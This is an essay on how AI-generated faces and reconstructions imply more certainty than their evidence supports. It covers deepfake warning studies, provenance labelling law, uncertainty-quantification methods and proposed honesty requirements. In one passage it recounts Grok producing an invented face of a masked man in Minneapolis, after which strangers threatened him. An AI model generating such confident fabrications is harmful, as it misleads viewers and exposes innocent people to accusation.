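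Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with much larger groups. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, who read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A specific warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions and a habit of seeking publicity. Even combined with the warning, this information only halved the video's effect compared with an unflagged video of a respected doctor. The warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, so a small label in a social media feed would probably have less effect.

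Spearing and colleagues suggest that when people learn part of a story is false, they are left with a gap in their understanding of what happened, and may keep using the false part because they have nothing to replace it with. The briefing about the accident, for example, named no other driver. A caption that tells a detective not to rely on a portrait also leaves a gap, because he still doesn't know what the man looks like. If this explanation is right, a warning should work better when it comes with something to use instead, such as a list of the features the DNA supports.

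Other results are more favourable to warnings. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a 2025 study by Wittenberg and colleagues in which labels on AI-generated posts reduced belief in the posts but had little effect on whether people expected to engage with them. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning that AI systems make errors, combined with a later correction, entirely removed the influence of a misleading AI-written article. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that videos of politicians were real but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad impression had largely faded by the end of the week, however.

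Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it means that warnings do nothing. In all four deepfake experiments that compared warned with unwarned viewers, specific warnings reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. Their argument applies to fabricated confessions, which provide no evidence once people know they are fake. A DNA portrait does provide some evidence, so the right response is to believe some parts and not others.

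A general label cannot lead viewers to trust each detail according to how likely it is. Suppose a portrait shows blue eyes, which are 90 percent likely given the evidence, and a cleft chin, which is 20 percent likely. Without a label, a viewer is 90 percent sure of both, so her confidence is right for the eyes but 70 points too high for the chin. If a label makes her 50 percent sure of both, her confidence is 40 points too low for the eyes and 30 points too high for the chin. Her average error is 35 points either way. The table above shows this indiscriminate effect in real data, since the specific warning also lowered belief in the genuine recording when researchers falsely attached it.

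### Where a picture came from and how likely it is

A label can describe a picture's origin ("made by AI") or its certainty ("blue eyes, 89 percent"). Origin doesn't determine certainty, though people often treat it as if it did. A Parabon portrait drawn entirely by hand would need no AI label, but its predicted jaw would be just as unreliable. Software might also restore a slightly blurred photograph so well that the result deserved nearly as much trust as the original scene. The notice on Goodyear's wanted pictures gives only their origin.

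Labels showing where an image came from help keep people from mistaking a generated face for a photograph, particularly when they are attached to the image itself. General warnings that fakes exist do little to help people spot them. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British study in which people had to pick the one deepfake out of five videos. They succeeded 21.6 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

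Technology companies and governments have concentrated on recording where images come from. *Content Credentials* are a record attached to an image file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the standard. A credential can list who made a file, when, with which tools and whether AI was involved. The coalition warns in its guide that this information "alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". The standard allows organisations to add their own kinds of statement, so a company could attach a probability for each feature of a face. The signature would prove that the company had supplied the probabilities and that nobody had altered them since, but not that they were right.

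Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Companies that provide image generators must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and those whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Anyone who uses such a system professionally to make a deepfake must also disclose that the content is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the aim is to let people know when what they see comes from AI. Article 50 does not require anyone to indicate how likely a generated picture is to be correct.

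Even the duty to disclose origin has gaps. It does not cover purely personal use, which would include many people who upload a masked face to a chatbot out of curiosity, although the chatbot's provider must still mark the file. Social media platforms that only pass on other people's content are not responsible under the Act, though the Commission encourages them to preserve the marks. Systems that the law authorises for investigating crimes are also exempt, so a European police force might be able to publish a face like Goodyear's without a notice.

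The definition of a deepfake may also not cover DNA portraits. CEPIC's *The transparency obligations of the AI Act take effect* quotes the definition, which requires that the content resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. A DNA portrait is meant to resemble an existing person but may not, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether the attempt is enough.

Certainty labels need numbers to be of much use. Joslyn and Savelli cite research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50 to 99 percent, while their readings of "possible" clustered around 5 percent and 55 percent. One reader could therefore take a portrait captioned "a possible likeness" far more seriously than another.

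No published study appears to have put numerical certainty labels on generated faces and measured what people believed. The nearest equivalent is the key beside the temperature bracket, because it explained a prediction and not its origin. More than a third of readers still misread the forecast. The hurricane instruction suggests that a better caption would directly deny the expected mistake. For a DNA portrait, it might read "The DNA does not show the shape of this man's nose, mouth or jaw." But viewers who followed that caption would have to ignore most of the picture.

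### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Admitting uncertainty may reduce public trust in police forces, laboratories and software companies less than they might fear. Van der Bles and colleagues tested its effect on trust in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of which ran on the BBC News website. They gave people facts about subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while a numerical range had little effect on trust.

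Joslyn and LeClerc found in 2012 that people trusted weather forecasts more when they included numerical uncertainty than when they gave a single value. Including it also reduced the loss of trust when a forecast turned out wrong, and later work found the same advantages among people with a high school education or less. People already know that forecasts are uncertain, so a precise one can seem less honest than one with a range.

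The evidence is mixed. A conference abstract, *Interaction Modulates Visual Interpretation and Trust in Uncertainty Visualizations*, cites research in which viewers trusted simple displays with one clear pattern more, and other research in which showing uncertainty helped viewers judge how much to trust a display. The abstract suggests that the effect on trust may depend on the viewer. People could also read a suspect's portrait differently from a weather forecast, because they see forecasts every day and can compare them with the sky, but few ever see such a portrait next to the suspect's real face.

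Keeping people's trust high is also the wrong goal for a picture that deserves little. If a detective becomes less confident in a portrait because the report beside it shows no evidence for the jaw, the report has improved his judgement. It matters more whether he still trusts the laboratory and the parts of the portrait that the evidence supports, such as the eye colour. Van der Bles and colleagues' results suggest that he might still trust the laboratory, but their study tested numbers in news stories, not pictures.

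A laboratory that offered twelve faces or a table of odds would be at a disadvantage against one that sold a single convincing portrait, even if buyers considered both honest. Susan Walsh says police already choose Parabon's portraits over the probabilities that her tool gives them for free. The Navy's experiments also found that people tend to prefer realistic displays even though they read them less well.

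## Computing how much of an image the evidence supports

An image generator doesn't output the probabilities needed for a table of odds or an array of faces. Engineers can estimate them by generating more pictures, training a second network to predict how the answer could differ, or checking the system's predictions against cases with known answers.

### Running the generator again

The simplest method is to run a generator several times on the same evidence, with new random noise each time, and see where the images differ. *FixAnything* (Vuong, Ramanan and Narasimhan, 2026) applies this method to a video generator that cleans up footage of 3D scenes. Software first reconstructs a scene from a few photographs, and the generator then fills in whatever the photographs missed. The team ran the generator five times and calculated how much each pixel varied. Sky and ground hardly changed, while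 buildings, which the generator could complete in many ways, changed a lot.

They then compared the results with the real scenes. The quarter of pixels that varied least scored 25.7 decibels on average, and the quarter that varied most scored 14.4. These figures are *peak signal-to-noise ratios* (PSNR), which put the average squared error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

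Here M is the largest value a pixel can have. Each 10-decibel increase in the score means a squared error ten times smaller. A score of 25.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 percent of the full brightness range, and 14.4 to about 19 percent. Variation between runs therefore separated fairly reliable pixels from unreliable ones. Vuong and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and part of the gap may exist because plain areas such as sky are easy to get right.

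Disagreement between samples predicts their error because, for a perfect generator, the truth is like one more random draw from the posterior distribution. If the evidence leaves the width of the nose uncertain by a standard deviation of 3 mm, two noses sampled by such a generator typically differ by 4.2 mm, and a sampled nose typically differs from the real one by the same amount. A user could therefore estimate the error by measuring how much the samples differ.

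Commercial generators usually produce less variety than the evidence allows, so their images differ less from each other than from the real face. If the generated nose widths had a standard deviation of only 1.5 mm, two of them would typically differ by 2.1 mm, but each would typically be 3.4 mm from the real width.

A few runs can also miss rare possibilities. In *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023) hid the eyes in a photograph and had a generator fill them in. None of the first ten faces wore glasses, but two in a hundred did. Ten runs would miss a feature that rare 82 percent of the time, and a user would need 149 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

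### Beard or no beard

Suppose a generator gives a masked man a beard in seven runs out of ten. Each pixel on his chin is dark in seven pictures and skin-coloured in three, so a map of per-pixel variation marks the whole chin as uncertain. The map would look the same if each small patch of chin were dark or light independently of its neighbours, which would produce an unrealistic, speckled chin. The map therefore doesn't show that the man is either bearded or clean-shaven, or that the moustache usually comes with the beard.

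Nehme, Yair and Michaeli (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components*, argue that this usually makes such maps of little practical use. They propose showing the *principal components* of the posterior distribution, the patterns of change that account for most of its variation. In the beard example, the first component would darken the chin and upper lip together. Adding it to the posterior mean, which shows a blurry half-beard, gives a beard, and subtracting it gives a bare chin.

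Software can find these patterns by comparing many generated pictures, but this is slow. One generator in the team's comparison needed 457,000 passes through its network to produce the hundred samples for each photograph. Nehme and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the components in one pass:

1. A first network estimates the posterior mean for a damaged training photograph.
2. The software subtracts this estimate from the true photograph, which leaves the error.
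3. A second network proposes several patterns of change, and the software keeps them from overlapping.
4. Training adjusts the second network so that its patterns account for as much of the error as possible.

Each photograph supplies only one error, so the network has to learn what other errors were possible from photographs with similar evidence. It was trained on 24,183 photographs of celebrities. When the mouth was hidden, one component opened and closed it, and another changed the area beside the jaw from background to shadow. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) describes a way to compute components for an existing network that removes noise from faces. Each component typically affected a different part of the image.

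Components summarise the uncertainty poorly when the evidence is weak. In Nehme and colleagues' tests, the first five accounted for roughly 30 percent of the squared error when the mouth was hidden, but about 2 percent when the network had to enlarge small, noisy photographs eightfold. The five components also pointed in almost entirely different directions from the five the team calculated from other generators' samples, although both sets performed about equally well. With so little evidence, many patterns matter about equally, and there may be no short list of the main ways a face could differ. The team designed the method mainly for scientific imaging, where measurements are usually better.

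### Trees and deliberately varied sets

A component describes a gradual change, but whether a face has a beard is closer to a choice between distinct alternatives. Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees*, trained a network to produce a tree of alternatives. The posterior mean, at the root, splits into a few alternative pictures, each with a probability, and these split again. The probabilities of the branches add up to that of the picture they came from, so a 70 percent branch for "beard" might divide into 50 percent for a full beard and 20 percent for a short one.

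When the team hid the top 70 percent of a handwritten digit, the first branches showed a 7 and a 9, and later branches showed different ways of writing each digit. For a hidden mouth, the branches differed in lip size, jaw shape and whether the mouth was open. During training, the software mainly corrects the branch closest to the true picture, so different branches come to represent different possibilities.

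The team used 100 faces to test trees with three branches at each split. They followed the branch closest to the true face, which a real user could not do. Even so, when the mouth was hidden, the score rose only from 20.1 decibels at the root to 20.4 two levels down, which means the squared error fell by about 7 percent.

They also checked the probabilities by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the tree gave to the correct branch. Lower scores are better, and giving each of three branches an equal chance would score 1.10. The trees scored 0.9 for mouths and 1.3 for eyes, so their probabilities for eyes were worse than equal odds. The test photographs came from a different collection than the training photographs, which may explain the poor result. The pictures in the trees are averages of many possible faces, so they look blurry near the root.

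Cohen and colleagues' study of the missing glasses offers a way to show sharp faces instead. Their software generates a hundred faces and picks one at random. It then repeatedly adds the face least like those already chosen, until it has five. People judged these sets more varied than five faces chosen at random.

Participants also said whether any face in a set was very similar to a new one from the same generator. They found one about 60 percent of the time for both varied and random sets, so the varied sets of five represented the generator's output about as well as the random ones. The test did not measure whether any of the faces resembled the real person. A varied set also makes rare features look more common than they are. Glasses that appear in two faces out of a hundred might appear in one of the five shown, so a viewer would also need to see how many of the hundred have them.

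### A guarantee from past errors

Trees, components and repeated runs all depend on a network having learned the right probabilities. *Conformal prediction* instead uses the system's errors on a *calibration set* of cases with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to turn almost any prediction into a range that contains the truth at a chosen rate.

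Suppose a laboratory predicts nose widths from photographs of masked people and will accept an error rate of 10 percent:

1. The laboratory recruits 99 people whose photographs the system has never seen, measures their noses and photographs them in masks.
2. The system predicts each width, and the laboratory records the gap between prediction and truth in millimetres as an error score.
3. The laboratory sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold. Suppose it is 5 mm.
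4. For a new masked man, the system predicts 36 mm, and the laboratory reports a range of 31 to 41 mm.

The 90th score is the right one because, if the new man is the same kind of case as the other 99, his unknown error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors. The range contains his true width if his error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90 in 100. For n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the laboratory takes the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a 10 percent error rate and fewer than nine cases, that position is beyond the end of the list, and the only range with a guarantee is infinitely wide.

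The new case is "the same kind of case" as the earlier ones if they are all *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases, including the new one, leaves their joint probabilities unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). The guarantee requires exchangeability but does not require the model to be correct (*Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*, 2026).

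A system that predicts poorly needs wide ranges to meet its guarantee. If widths in the population average 36 mm with a standard deviation of 5 mm, a system that ignored every photograph and always answered 36 mm would have a threshold of about 8 mm. Its range of 28 to 44 mm would contain the true width 90 percent of the time but would be almost useless to a detective. Comparing this threshold with the 5 mm threshold of the system that uses the photographs shows how much the photographs help.

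For a feature such as a beard, the result is a list of possible answers. The error score can be 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the correct answer. If the threshold comes out at 0.75, the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 25 percent. If the system gives a man a 90 percent chance of having a beard, the list contains only "beard", while at 70 percent it contains both "beard" and "no beard".

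Ranges must be wider to cover a whole face than to cover one feature. If a laboratory gave 90 percent ranges for twenty independent features, all twenty would be right for only about 12 percent of people. It could instead use each person's largest error across the features as the score, which would guarantee that all twenty ranges are right together for 90 percent of people. If the errors follow bell curves of equal width, each range becomes about 1.7 times as wide.

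### From pixels to ages and glasses

Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, applied a method closely related to conformal prediction to medical and scientific images. In one experiment, a network reconstructed knee MRI scans from a quarter of the usual measurements, which would make scanning faster, and estimated a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's value. The researchers then multiplied the widths of all the ranges by one factor, which they chose using 3,474 other images. They could be 90 percent confident that the resulting ranges would contain at least 90 percent of the true pixel values on average.

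A map of the results is red where the ranges are wide and blue where they are narrow. In one scan, the map was red where the network had invented a feature. In another experiment, the network enlarged microscope images of a fruit fly's brain. The ranges correctly shrank to zero at every fourth pixel, because the input already contained those pixels.

The guarantee covers only 90 percent of pixels, so it can hold even if the ranges are wrong across an entire object. The knee images have 102,400 pixels, and an invented spot 50 pixels square would cover about 2.4 percent of them. The ranges also have the beard problem, since each one describes a single pixel.

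Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces*, gave ranges for attributes that people have names for, such as age, hair colour or smile. They used a face generator whose internal settings each control roughly one attribute. A second network estimated a range for each setting from a damaged photograph, and they adjusted the ranges on a calibration set. The generator then drew the face at both ends of each range.

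For one blurred photograph, the face at one end of the range wore glasses and the face at the other did not. The faces at the two ends looked almost the same when the photograph was undamaged, but like different people when a mask hid nearly everything. A viewer can understand such a pair without knowing any statistics.

Calibration requires the true settings for each face, which exist only for faces the generator made. For photographs of real celebrities, the team searched for settings that reproduced each picture and treated those as true. They calibrated on a mixture of these photographs and generated faces, so the guarantee is less secure for real people. The guarantee covers 90 percent of the attributes on average, so the range for glasses can often be wrong if the other ranges are right often enough. It also depends on each setting controlling one attribute, which the method cannot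 ensure.

### Video generators and world models

A generator could also produce a scene's likely future. A *world model* predicts how its surroundings will change, such as what a robot's camera will see after the robot moves its arm. It can be wrong about whole events as well as details.

Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art*, studied what disagreement between generated videos means. They gave the video generator Wan2.1 captions describing 250 modern artworks, but not the artworks themselves, and had it make four videos from each caption. They measured how much the four videos differed from one another and how closely they resembled the original artwork.

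| | Videos varied little | Videos varied a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Resembled the artwork | 60 | 97 |
| Missed the artwork | 37 | 56 |

The videos missed the artwork in 38 percent of the cases where they varied little and 37 percent of the cases where they varied a lot, so agreement between runs gave almost no indication of whether the videos were faithful. In *FixAnything*, more variation did go with more error. Its photographs showed parts of the real scene, whereas a caption leaves nearly everything unspecified, so a generator can fill the gaps with the same wrong default four times.

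Roy and colleagues also tried to identify the pattern of disagreement among the videos. Four videos can have the same average difference whether one is an outlier or they form two matching pairs. On artificial examples, their method identified the pattern with 98 percent accuracy, but the measure meant to detect two equal groups did no better than chance. A hidden beard can produce exactly that kind of split, with two videos showing a beard and two showing none. If a beard is 70 percent likely, there is also a 25 percent chance that all four videos will match on this feature.

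Neither study produced ranges with a guarantee. Conformal calibration could suit a world model well, because a robot's camera soon records what actually happened. But successive frames of one video are so alike that 99 of them would not count as 99 separate cases, and a robot that moved from a laboratory to a kitchen would need new calibration cases.

### When the guarantee does not apply

A conformal guarantee holds on average over many cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90 percent group A and 10 percent group B, where ranges that are always right for group A and always wrong for group B still meet a 90 percent target. DNA tests of eye colour carry a similar risk because they are less accurate outside Europe. A laboratory could calibrate separately for each group if it had enough people in each, but *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems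 via Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that a guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible.

The long-run success rate also depends on which people happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 cases and a 90 percent target, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, according to a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the rate between 88 and 92 percent.

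Some fields have the true answers this method needs. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) uses it in planning radiotherapy, where past treatment plans can supply them. A DNA laboratory could use volunteers who have given both their DNA and a face scan. But a general chatbot accepts any photograph from anyone, so when a user asks it to show a masked man's face, it has no collection of similar requests paired with the true faces.

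A company could build one, but Cooper and Farid's results for unmasked senators suggest that its answers would be of little use. In a city of a million people, a list that included the right person about 90 percent of the time would also include thousands of strangers. Even that result would apply only to people like senators in press photographs, not to a masked man in a bystander's shaky video.

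Without true answers, a user can only compare the generator's outputs with each other, and these may agree because the generator is biased, as Gemini's consistent but inaccurate versions of one senator suggest. In *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning*, Morales, Jurie and Fadili (2025) trained 30 copies of a small diffusion model on the same data, a set of points in eight clusters, changing only the random starting values. The copies learned noticeably different distributions, and they differed more when trained on less data. Sampling one copy thousands of times would not have revealed these differences.

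Few companies would train a large image generator 30 times to find out how much its faces depend on chance in training. A user could instead compare generators from several companies, but generators trained on similar photographs may make the same mistakes.

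## What honesty would require of systems that answer in pictures

If a chatbot writes "he has a cleft chin" when nothing in the evidence shows his chin, the company behind it has given a bad answer. Generating a face with a cleft chin seems to give the same bad answer. But some philosophers deny that anyone can claim something with a picture, and if they are right, answering with a generated face can't be dishonest in the way that answering with a sentence can.

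### Whether a picture can make a claim

A photograph of a cup "does not assert, deny, or qualify", according to the blog Thoughts on Art and Teaching (2015). A drawing of a bare chin might mean that the man has no beard, that nobody knows whether he has one, or that the artist was practising chins. Only words can settle which meaning is intended. On this view, the words around a picture make the claim, and the picture just illustrates it. People often attribute to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein the similar view that pictures get their meaning from uses that language defines, though Nyíri, in *Wittgenstein’s philosophy of pictures*, finds both his early and later views less straightforward.

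The remark about the cup is true of a picture by itself, but it is also true of a nod. A nod has no grammar, yet a man who nods when a police officer asks "Is this your car?" has claimed that the car is his, because the question provides the sentence he is agreeing to. People can make claims with pictures in the same way. If a detective asks a witness what the thief looked like and she holds up a photograph, she has claimed that he looked like the person in it. If she later realises that it shows somebody else, she should correct her answer.

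Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) defend an account of this kind, on which people make assertions with pictures and those assertions can be true or false. An assertion can be indirect in its content or in its target, the thing the picture is supposed to be about, which explains how an accurate, unedited picture can be used to make a false claim. If a tenant asks what a flat looks like now and the landlord sends a photograph from before the flood, the landlord has given a false answer with an accurate photograph. *Können Bilder Argumente sein?* ("Can pictures be arguments?") concludes that pictures contribute essentially to arguing without being arguments themselves. Even on that view, a person who uses a picture to make a case is responsible for what the picture contributes.

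On the assertion view, it is hard to tell how much of a picture someone is claiming to be true. An artist who paints a green dinosaur is probably making a claim about its shape but not its colour, and adult readers mostly know that. Parabon draws its suspects as slim 25-year-olds without claiming that they are slim or 25. But viewers of a generated face have no settled convention for telling which features are meant as claims.

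Goodyear's wanted pictures are a problem for the illustration view. The police published them so that somebody would recognise a suspect, which can only work if he looks roughly like the picture. The police are therefore claiming a resemblance, despite the notice on the pictures that they do not depict a real person.

Requests to edit a photograph are hard for both views. "Remove this person's face mask" and "remove the lamppost from my holiday photo" are both instructions, but the first user may hope to learn what the person looks like, while nobody expects to learn what was behind the lamppost. The wording of the requests may not show this difference.

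Even if Grok can't claim anything, because it has no beliefs and no reputation to lose, xAI offers it to the public as something that answers questions, and xAI can stand behind an answer or decline to give one. A duty of honesty can therefore rest on a weaker premise than the claim that pictures assert things, namely that whoever answers a factual question with a picture is responsible for the beliefs it predictably gives the person who asked. We already hold people to this standard with words. A dealer selling a car that has crashed misleads the buyer if he tells her only true things, chosen so that she concludes it never has.

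### Seven requirements

If that premise is right, a picture should leave the person who asked for it no more confident in any feature than the evidence warrants. This leads to seven requirements, each of which a developer could test.

1. The system should tell a factual request from a creative one. A request for a villain's face has no wrong answer, but a request for a particular man's face does. To test this, a developer could attach the same photograph to pairs of requests with different purposes, have people sort them, and count how often the system agrees. If people can't tell the purpose either, the system should ask.
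2. The system should not show a feature more definitely than the evidence supports. The developer can run it on volunteers whose appearance is on record and check every feature it draws sharply. If the standard is 90 percent and sharply drawn beards are right 60 percent of the time, it draws too many of them sharply.
3. The system should mark invented detail or leave it out. Features that look the same whoever the evidence is about come from the model's defaults, and features that change from run to run on the same evidence come from random noise. Viewers who see the marked picture once should be able to point to the invented parts.
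4. If the system shows alternatives, it should show them in proportion to their probability. When seven in ten of its pictures have a beard, about seven in ten of the real people should have one.
5. The system should state its confidence in words or numbers tied to measured accuracy. The developer can collect a hundred features labelled "90 percent" and count the correct ones. A calibrated system will usually get between 84 and 96.
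6. The information about confidence should stay with the file. The developer can post the picture on the main social media sites, download it, crop it and take a screenshot, and see what survives.
7. The system should decline when it would have to invent almost everything that matters to the user. The test is whether people do better with the picture than with the original evidence and a plain description.

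The second requirement applies to the whole answer. Together, twelve sharp faces with twelve different jaws don't specify the jaw, although each face does by itself. The fourth requirement is risky to follow in public, because a dozen faces resemble many more strangers than one does. In a police appeal, it may be safer to give the odds in words.

The sixth is harder than it sounds because a screenshot creates a new file without the Content Credentials attached to the old one. Anything a viewer must know therefore has to be part of the picture. Grok's visible watermark survived on the Utah sheriff's page, but it showed only where the picture came from. A system could instead leave the jaw blank and print "not visible in the video" across it, which nobody could crop out without losing part of the head.

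The seventh depends on the right comparison. The fair test is to search a database with the visible half of the face, then with the completed face, and see which search finds the right person more often. If the completed face does no better, the invented half has only made the picture more convincing. Showing that the completed face resembles its owner more than a random face does is not enough, because the user already has the masked photograph.

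A police force could draw realistically only what the witness remembers, such as the hoodie and the glasses on the forehead, and leave the eyelids unfinished. Officer Bonasera would object that such a picture is useless because people ignore pictures that look unfinished. He may be right that people would ignore it, but if a portrait stops being useful once its invented parts are gone, those parts were attracting attention without carrying any information about the man.

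A better version of his objection is that people recognise faces as wholes, so an acquaintance of the suspect might recognise a complete face with a plausible jaw more easily than a face with a gap in it. Scott and colleagues' proposal to fill forgotten features with the likeliest ones relies on a similar hope. A naming experiment could settle this. If people correctly named complete faces clearly more often, a police force would have a good reason to publish one with the guessed features listed underneath.

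### Unmasking a face

Suppose a user uploads a still of a masked officer and asks to see his face, as people did in Minneapolis. A system that met the requirements would enlarge the frame by ordinary resizing, describe what is visible, and explain that the mask hides the mouth and jaw, without generating the hidden features.

A system need not refuse every request to remove a mask. Someone might want to repair a wedding photograph from 2020 by removing her grandmother's mask, and she can upload other pictures that show the lower half of her grandmother's face. Another user may want to see a masked superhero with his mask off, which is a creative request. A system that refuses these two people fails the first requirement as badly as one that draws the officer's face.

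Refusals should reduce the number of such pictures, even though some users will go to another system. In Minneapolis, Grok was part of the site where people were already posting, and it replied in public. A user who has to leave the site, find another generator and upload the still again may lose interest. Refusals won't prevent these pictures, because one persistent user can supply a picture to a million people, and anyone can run a downloadable model without a company's permission. That doesn't justify making the pictures, since the same reasoning would excuse any false answer that a competitor is willing to give. It is a better reason to also have rules about who may publish and use such pictures.

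### Drawing a suspect from DNA

An honest answer about a DNA sample would consist mostly of words and numbers. It would give the person's sex and ancestry and the odds for eye, hair and skin colour, with accuracy figures from people of similar ancestry. It would also estimate how many people in the area fit the description. The laboratory could include pictures of the parts it can predict, such as patches of eye colour sized according to their probability, which would help a detective who finds it hard to imagine an "intermediate" eye colour.

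The laboratory should not release portraits until its method has passed the kind of line-up test that Parabon appears never to have published. It could then print the success rate beside each portrait.

Police may find this answer disappointing. In Edmonton, it would have been a single sentence that described a great many men. It could have helped police check a list of existing suspects, but it would have been nearly useless as a public appeal. A laboratory that followed the requirements voluntarily would probably lose customers to Parabon, so the requirements would work better if police forces or legislators imposed them on every supplier.

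### Ageing a photograph of a missing child

When a child has been missing for years, her last photograph no longer shows what she looks like. Forensic artists at the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children draw her at her present age, using that photograph and pictures of her parents and siblings at that age.

This evidence is much richer than a video of a masked stranger. It shows the whole face and the eye colour, and relatives' photographs show how faces in the family tend to grow. The artist still has to invent the haircut, the weight and perhaps the teeth. Mistakes are also less harmful here, because a wrong report usually leads police to check a child's identity, while the Minneapolis face led strangers to threaten a man. A system that refused this request would block a good use for little benefit.

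The psychologists Steve Charman and Rolando Carol concluded from experiments in 2012 that age-progressed images may make missing children harder to recognize by increasing the number of children who seem like plausible matches. This is a reason not to show many possible faces for one missing child. One aged picture beside the last real photograph, with a line such as "her hair, weight and teeth are guesses", would convey the uncertainty without adding faces for people to match.

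This is the easiest of the four requests to calibrate. Millions of adults have photographs of themselves as children. With consent, a developer could age several thousand of these, compare the results with the adults' real faces, and ask people who know the adults to identify them from the aged pictures. The developer should test different ages separately, because a picture that covers three years of growth is bound to be more accurate than one that covers fifteen.

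### Rebuilding a ruin

A false picture of a building can make people believe something false about the past, though it won't lead anyone to accuse an innocent man. Archaeologists took that harm seriously enough to write rules. As Denard (2012) explains in *A New Introduction to the London Charter*, they conceived the charter in 2006 to keep computer-based visualisation methodologically rigorous, and published a fuller version in 2009.

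According to the London Charter's *The Principles*, people should normally use a computer visualisation only when it is the most appropriate method available. They should document how they identify and evaluate their sources, and publish enough information for others to understand and evaluate the result. They should also make clear whether a picture shows a site's existing state, an evidence-based restoration or a hypothetical reconstruction, and how uncertain it is. Archaeologists call the record of the choices behind a picture *paradata*.

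Suppose a temple's floor and the lowest metre of its walls survive, and 14 of 20 comparable temples had pitched roofs. An honest reconstruction could show the surviving stones as they look today and the rest of the walls in plain grey. Viewers could switch between a pitched and a flat roof, with the count of 14 in 20 shown beside the switch. This would satisfy the first six requirements and would probably interest visitors more than an image of a finished temple. If only the floor survived, the Charter's rule about appropriate methods might call for a ground plan, much as the seventh requirement would.

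The Charter assumes that a person chose the roof and can explain why. When a museum types a request into an image generator, the roof depends on random noise and the training photographs, so there is no person's reasoning to record. The museum would have to create the record by supplying the surviving parts as fixed evidence, running the generator many times, and comparing the range of roofs it produces with what archaeologists know about similar temples.

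Sheppard (2001), in *Guidance for crystal ball gazers*, considered the same question for computer pictures of how a landscape would look after a change such as a new development. He warned about the risks of their growing but unstructured use in planning and public communication, and called for accepted procedures, training and shared databases. He also proposed a code of ethics under which people who prepare such pictures should disclose the uncertainty in them and avoid the techniques of sales material. Avoiding those techniques matters because the company that wants planning permission often pays for the picture, just as a DNA laboratory sells its own portraits.

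Both codes are voluntary, and both rely on trained people who make relatively few pictures and have a professional reputation to protect. Today anyone can make a convincing reconstruction by typing a sentence, and most people who do so will never read a code of ethics. The duties that Sheppard gave to the preparer therefore now better suit the company that builds the generator.

### What developers ask of their models

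OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, harm minimisation, includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

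For a masked man, these values lead to the same conclusion as the seven requirements. The model can't determine what his mouth looks like, and after Minneapolis a false accusation is a foreseeable consequence of drawing it. But a model could arguably comply by drawing the face and adding a caveat in the text of its reply. The user could then post the picture without the caveat, so the principle needs something like the sixth requirement to work for images.

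The first Model Spec, in 2024, ranked a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. If these outcomes are equally spaced in value, answering confidently beats not answering only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. A face invented for a masked stranger is much more likely to be wrong.

The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on the model's judgement in situations that its instructions don't address. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), was that in many of the new examples several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request to unmask a face is a difficult case because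 the same words could come from someone curious about a film character or someone trying to find a real man.

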